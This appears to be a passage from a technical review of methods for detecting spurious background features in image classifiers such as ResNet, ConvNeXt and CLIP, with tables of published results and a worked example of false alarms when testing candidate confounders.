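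The other change is that several newer methods list suspected confounders, which someone can then add to the vocabulary and test. In *Concept Regions Matter*, for example, averaging CLIP's predictions over pictures with roads gave "zebra", "trailer truck" and "street sign" as the top classes. Perhaps "zebra" comes from zebra crossings. This method finds only associations with backgrounds that someone has already sorted, so other researchers have looked for candidates inside the network.

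### Harmful spurious features in ImageNet

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call a spurious feature harmful if it can trigger a class when the class's object isn't in the picture. Their main example is a bird feeder that leads networks to answer "hummingbird". As a query, this is

∃x ( Feeder(x) ∧ ¬ShowsHummingbird(x) ∧ f(x) = "hummingbird" )

This definition doesn't cover every way a classifier can depend on the background. If a classifier predicted "wolf" only when an image contained both snow and a long muzzle, the snow wouldn't count as harmful, even though the classifier would misclassify every wolf standing on grass.

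To find candidates, they split a network's score for a class into a constant and a sum of contributions:

score(x) = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …

Each contribution corresponds to one direction in which the training images of that class vary. For each of the main directions, a program starts from a grey picture and changes it to make the contribution as large as possible. If the final picture shows a feeder and no bird, and the network confidently labels it "hummingbird", the feeder is a likely confounder. The method needs a network trained to resist small changes to pixels, because with an ordinary network the generated picture would be noise.

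A person then looked at ten candidates per class, along with the training images that showed each one most strongly. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes in ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 230 classes remained. The feeder was fully visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training images, so a classifier can come to rely on a feature that is missing from most of a class's pictures.

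For 100 of the features, the researchers collected 75 real photographs each that show the feature without the object, and named the collection Spurious ImageNet. A network's score is the probability, averaged over the 100 classes, that a genuine picture of the class gets a higher probability for that class than a picture with only the feature. A network that ignored the features should score 1.

| Network | Training data | Score |
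|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 used for the search | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.921 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger collection in which some of the spurious features, such as bird feeders and eucalyptus, are classes of their own, which probably explains part of the improvement. Setting positive spurious contributions to zero raised the first network's score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, which is good evidence that the network relies on spurious features through these directions.

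A photograph entered the collection only if at least two of four particular networks misclassified it. One of the four was the ResNet50 in the first row, so its low score is partly a result of this selection. A new network with different weaknesses could score well and still have many harmful features.

### Reading candidates from the weights

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, by Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, proposes BEE, a method that requires no misclassified images. BEE trains a single linear layer on top of CLIP, starting each class's weights at CLIP's embedding of the class name. Training moves the weights away from the name and towards whatever helps to predict the class. If the weights for "fire truck" have moved towards "firemen", firemen are a suspected confounder.

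The candidates are keywords from automatically generated captions of the training images. A language model and a dictionary remove words related to the classes themselves. For class k with weights wₖ and a concept with embedding c, the score is

wₖ · c − the smallest wⱼ · c over all classes j

For a linear layer, adding a little of c to an embedding raises the score for class k, relative to the class that c favours least, in proportion to this number. The number therefore directly measures the layer's dependence on the concept, but it doesn't measure whether a real fireman in an image changes CLIP's embedding in the direction of the word "firemen".

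To test that, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures for each of several prompts and checked by hand that the pictures matched.

| Animal | Added to the picture | Correct without the addition | Correct with it | Predicted instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| peafowl | firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | fire truck, 93.4% |
| Bernese mountain dog | shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |
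| Mexican hairless dog | man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | crossword, 36.6% |

The peafowl result is very convincing because 93.4% of the answers were "fire truck". A smaller or partly hidden bird might explain some of the lost accuracy, but not that many "fire truck" answers. The Bernese mountain dog result is less clear, since about half of the pictures got some other wrong label. ImageNet has a class for carbonara, so some of those labels may have been reasonable descriptions of the pasta.

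Other networks trained on ImageNet had the same weakness to varying degrees. Accuracy on the pictures of peafowl with firemen was 30.1% for ResNet50 and 81.5% for a Swin transformer. This suggests that the association comes at least partly from ImageNet and not only from CLIP.

BEE can also help when the confounding is complete. The researchers removed every water bird on land and every land bird on water from the Waterbirds training data, then trained the linear layer with a penalty for treating the classes differently on the concepts BEE flagged. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% for a penalty on random concepts. The training images alone could not have separated birds from backgrounds, but CLIP's text encoder had learned what "forest" means from other pictures. The same approach barely helped on celebrity photographs, where worst-group accuracy rose from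 9.6% to 10.4%.

The captions limit what BEE can find, because a captioning program is unlikely to mention a faint watermark or the blue padding that helped one network to recognise aeroplanes. The filter can also raise false alarms. BEE's list for water birds includes "swimming", which is arguably part of being a water bird.

### Learning from mistakes

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues get their candidate confounders from misclassified images. Their method needs class labels for the images but no background labels. It first splits the network's activations on small image patches into about ten recurring patterns per class, such as "sea" or "bird's head". For each misclassified image, it then moves the activations in the direction that most reduces the error and checks which patterns appear or disappear.

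Their reasoning is that a water bird mistaken for a land bird still has the body of a water bird, so the missing evidence is probably the sea. For a land bird mistaken for a water bird, the sea is probably what misled the network. A pattern's score is

½ ( share of missed images in which it appears + share of wrongly included images in which it disappears )

with cases of the opposite change subtracted. If "sea" appeared in 15 of 20 missed water birds and disappeared from 6 of 10 land birds labelled as water birds, its score would be ½ (0.75 + 0.6) = 0.675. The researchers treat anything above 0.55 as a bias.

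On Waterbirds, patterns above this threshold came mostly from the background. Suppressing them raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random patterns gave 43.7%. On celebrity photographs, where hair colour was confounded with gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. The patterns there seemed to represent the length and shape of hair. Gender affects many parts of a face at once, and small patches don't capture it well.

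The method can't score any pattern if the network makes no mistakes. This would happen with the toy classifier, which is always right on the 80 wolves and huskies from earlier. The method can also raise false alarms. If reeds hide a water bird's body, for example, the step would add "bird's head", even though that is a good reason for the label. In tests on coloured digits, no pattern in an unbiased network scored above 0.7, but some could have scored between 0.55 and 0.7.

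### When the background is legitimate evidence

Even a correct finding that a classifier uses the background may not reveal a fault. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that networks trained only on the backgrounds of nine ImageNet classes reached around 40% to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. So backgrounds contain information about the objects in front of them, and people use this context too.

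Many tests treat any influence from outside the object as a warning sign. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) remove one of an image's 196 patches at a time and record how much the confidence in the correct class drops. They then divide the average drop for patches outside the object's box by the average drop for patches inside it. A result above 1 counts as evidence of a spurious correlation. Vision transformers can process an image with a patch missing, so this test avoids the errors that filling the gap can introduce. But removing single patches may miss a large background such as snow. If snow fills 100 patches, 99 remain after each removal, and the confidence may hardly change.

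Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* that a network's use of background pixels does not necessarily mean it has overfitted. They generated pictures of 82 German traffic signs. Half of the datasets showed signs in their likely surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, and the other half showed them in random surroundings. They trained three kinds of network and measured what share of the positive importance in a saliency map fell on the sign.

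The table shows the results for signs seen from the front. Kernel SHAP hides parts of the image in many combinations, while Grad-CAM uses the network's gradients.

| Network | SHAP, random surroundings | SHAP, likely surroundings | Grad-CAM, random surroundings | Grad-CAM, likely surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
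| ResNet50 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Networks trained with likely surroundings usually gave the background more importance, as expected. But even when the surroundings were random and couldn't help, SHAP assigned about a quarter to a third of the importance to pixels outside the sign. For ConvNeXt-Small, which version appears to rely more on the background depends on the kind of map used. The background's share of importance depends far more on the choice of network and map than on the training data, so it's hard to say what share would be healthy.

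Sielemann and colleagues think that some of the background's importance comes from recognising a sign's outline, which requires comparing the sign with what is behind it. When they trained ConvNeXt-Small on triangular signs alone, the share of importance on the sign rose from 0.58 to 0.66. That fits their explanation, but the new task also had 25 classes instead of 82, so it may just have been easier.

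In the same study, training with likely surroundings consistently improved accuracy on test pictures with likely surroundings. The improvement was statistically significant but tiny. With frontal views, it raised ConvNeXt-Small's accuracy from 99.88% to 99.89%. However, in 16 of 18 comparisons, networks trained with likely surroundings and tested with random ones had the worst accuracy. With strongly varying camera angles, training with likely surroundings raised ConvNeXt-Small's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points on test pictures that also had them, and lowered it by 0.08 points on those that didn't. The study makes a good case against using saliency maps to diagnose overfitting, but a much weaker one for letting a network use the background.

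Radar images provide stronger evidence of harm. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports that networks identified vehicles with 73.3% accuracy on one standard collection from only a thin frame of background. On a second collection, accuracy from the background alone was 75.6% for scenes in the training data and 6.9% for new scenes. Removing the background raised accuracy on the new scenes by 8 points, to 30.8%, so the background was misleading once the location changed.

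The two cases differ in whether the correlation will last. German regulations put wildlife warnings on country roads, so a network in a German car can probably rely on that correlation. A radar target, however, may appear outside the field where it was first recorded. A query can establish that a label depends on the background, but whether this is a fault depends on where people will use the classifier.

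*XAI-TRIS* (2023) points out that a background can help a network correct for the light in a picture even if it has no association with the class. Suppose a classifier estimates the light level from the background, subtracts it from the measured brightness of an animal's coat, and labels the animal "husky" if the result is at least 50. A husky with a coat of 60 in light of 20 has a measured brightness of 80, and 80 − 20 = 60, so the label is correct. If a tester pastes the same husky onto a scene with light of 40, the result falls to 80 − 40 = 40 and the label changes to "wolf". In a real photograph of that scene, the fur would have been brighter too, so the label would have stayed the same.

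The classifier does use the background by the definition of dependence, so the test's result is correct. But *XAI-TRIS* counts a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the class, and by that standard a map that highlights the background here is wrong. For someone deciding whether to deploy the classifier, it is more useful to know that the error occurs only in the pasted picture.

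### The four possible outcomes

Some false alarms come from the test itself, when the classifier doesn't use the feature being tested. For example, cutting a jaguar out of a photograph leaves a hole that can reveal the animal's pose and how the picture was framed. A network that succeeds on such pictures may be using the hole, so *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026), a study of recognising individual jaguars, fills it with generated scenery before testing the background. False alarms can also come from concept vectors that include the concept's usual background, and from counterexamples that no camera would produce.

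In the table's invented example, a method has proposed 100 background features, and the classifier relies on 10 of them. For each feature, a query tests whether changing only that feature changes a label. The queries detect 80% of the features the classifier relies on and falsely flag 10% of the rest.

| | Query positive | Query negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier relies on the feature (10)** | 8 correct findings | 2 misses. For example, the tester removed snow only from pictures of long-muzzled animals without collars, which the toy classifier labels "wolf" anyway. |
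| **Classifier doesn't rely on it (90)** | 9 false alarms. For example, the mask cut off the end of a wolf's muzzle when the tester replaced the snow, so a classifier that uses only the muzzle changed its answer. | 81 correct findings |

The query is fairly accurate, but only 8 of its 17 positive answers are right because most of the proposed features were harmless. If those 17 were retested with a second method that had the same error rates but made independent mistakes, about 6.4 real cases and 0.9 false alarms would remain on average. However, a second method that used the same masks would probably repeat the mistake with the muzzle. New photographs of wolves without snow would be a better second test. Neither test would find a watermark that was missing from the list of 100.
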